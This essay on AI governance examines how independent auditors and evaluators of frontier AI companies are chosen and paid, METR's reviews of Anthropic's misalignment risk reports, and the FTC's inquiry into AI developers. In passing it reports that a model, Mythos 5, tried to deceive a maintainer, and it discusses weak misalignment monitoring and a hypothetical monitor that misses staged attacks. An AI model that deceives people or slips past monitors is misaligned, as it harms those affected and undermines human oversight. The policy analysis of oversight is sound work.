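Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and, by default, pays it and negotiates the scope of its work. The auditor does not need accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can audit, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

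Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it now examines. Another firm might agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and customers might then mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods, state what they left out, and submit to outside review.

Expertise is also a problem. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine internal controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part of the job. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has begun to combine the two kinds of expertise with a company called AIUC. Their joint service pairs a standard audit of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

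Eleven days before the accord, evaluators proposed conditions for their independence in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The more than 100 signatories ask for evaluators who have full editorial control, are not owned or governed by an AI company, do no other significant business with one, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

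These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company could still pay its evaluator a fixed fee and hire a more lenient one the following year. With only six signatories, losing one as a client would cut an evaluator off from a large part of the market, so even an honest firm has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

Auditors of American listed companies face the same temptation, because their clients pay them. But a public board registers and inspects those auditors, and the law bars them from doing the bookkeeping for companies they audit. The accord has no equivalent of either safeguard.

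### What METR could learn from Anthropic's private report

A review published three weeks after the accord illustrates what an outsider can contribute. METR, the non-profit also reviewing the British test incident, examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's long assessment of the dangers of its own models, including Mythos 5. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

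Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, with an argument built from numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the milder kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is a poor substitute for an outside one.

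In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This affects how long the conclusion will hold, because limits on ability disappear as models improve, while good safeguards might protect against next year's models too.

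The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is the best argument for letting outsiders see private material.

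The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They called their work relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its claims, but they could not independently check that evidence or notice what was missing. A company can leave something out without meaning to. A reviewer who read only a summary of Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents would have missed the fourth incident, as Anthropic itself did.

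Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented. The published criticism is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated an unflattering review this time. But if companies keep such a veto, the public can't know how many harsher reviews they have blocked.

### More access, less published evidence

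Anthropic has since loosened these terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis. A week later, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) still questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

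The next assessment partly supported her doubts. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using extensive non-public data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have read the data differently, but no other expert outside the company could see it.

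METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what they were missing. An auditor under the accord has the right to make such disclosures only if the client agrees to it.

Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on a point that could affect the company's obligations under its own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its report lists a change to the automated AI research threshold since the previous edition. METR can argue that a model has crossed a threshold, but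 it cannot stop Anthropic from changing the threshold or make the company act.

Together, the reviews suggest that deeper access improves an outsider's judgement but makes the public more dependent on it. Readers can check reasoning based on public evidence, but they have to trust the reviewer when the decisive evidence is a trade secret. It then matters much more who chose and paid that reviewer.

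### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

The Federation of American Scientists, which also proposed that federal research centres run the secret cyber tests, has suggested making evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate by placing an evaluation clearinghouse between them. This could work if the clearinghouse, rather than the developer, assigned the evaluator, set the scope and paid the fee from a common fund. Northgate would still pay into the fund, but it could not punish a critical evaluator by hiring someone else.

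Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that such changes work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

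A clearinghouse for AI would face harder conditions. A second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent teams may get different results when they test the same model. Few organisations can evaluate advanced models, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to auditors they had not chosen. Even so, the Indian results suggest that repeat checks and a common fund could be worth having before anyone agrees on a perfect test.

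Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious design, regulatory markets, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcomes.

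For instance, the government might require a model's safeguards to withstand expert attackers for at least 100 hours. One private regulator might send inspectors to Northgate every month, while another might attack its models continuously with automated tools. The government could run surprise tests at a few developers and compare the results, so it wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better.

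This design would let rules change faster than legislation can, and private firms could pay the salaries that attract good engineers. But developers would still choose and pay their regulators, and would prefer lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The design therefore depends on a government that can measure outcomes well enough to catch a lenient regulator and is willing to revoke its licence.

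A private regulator's performance is hardest to measure for the worst risks. If a regulator oversees three developers for five years and none causes a catastrophe, the government learns very little, because even a careless regulator would probably have had the same record. The government would have to rely on substitutes such as the 100-hour rule, and private regulators might then focus on those instead of safety. A body like CAISSI could run the surprise tests, but it would need much more money and a legal right to access the models.

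Both designs also depend on someone deciding what counts as a good result. In a joint letter in October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged federal standards and independent testing. Common standards would make companies' audits easier to compare. Independent testing would go beyond the accord, which a company can satisfy with an audit of its procedures. The letter isn't binding, but support from both parties makes legislation somewhat more plausible.

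### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

American law already offers one check on what AI companies tell the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for evidence). According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

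The FTC needs no AI statute for this because the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any business. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deciding whether a company has broken these rules is legal validation.

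Suppose Northgate advertises that "independent auditors have confirmed that Heron's safeguards work", although its auditor checked only how quickly staff reviewed alerts. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the auditor's report and with internal emails showing that the monitor missed 30 of 50 staged attacks. It would need to show only that the claim was misleading and that customers cared about it, without deciding how dangerous Heron is.

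The FTC could make part of the accord enforceable. The accord doesn't legally require companies to hire an auditor, but if a company tells customers that it has an independent auditor and doesn't, it may be deceiving them. The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' data.

Unfairness could cover a company that made no false promises but left its customers exposed to harm. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue an unfairness claim against the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security. An AI developer that ignored a known flaw that let strangers hijack its customers' agents might face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the harm was substantial and that the customers could not reasonably have avoided it.

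The law limits what the FTC can demand. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name specific measures, and choosing them well would require the kind of evidence that safety institutes produce.

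Consumer protection law also doesn't set a maximum level of uplift or require developers to submit models for testing before release. It is poorly suited to risks that fall mainly on third parties, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, because the FTC would have to explain how they were injured as consumers. A company can release a dangerous model without violating the law against deception if it describes the model honestly. That law may even encourage companies to publish less about safety, since doing so reduces their risk of making a false statement.

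The FTC's inquiry is also linked to the accord through the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported in October that the FTC chairman would help lead it. Ferguson thus helps oversee the voluntary promises of two companies that his agency is investigating. This may help the FTC notice a broken promise, but it also gives companies reason to worry that what they tell the task force will be used in the investigation. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios.
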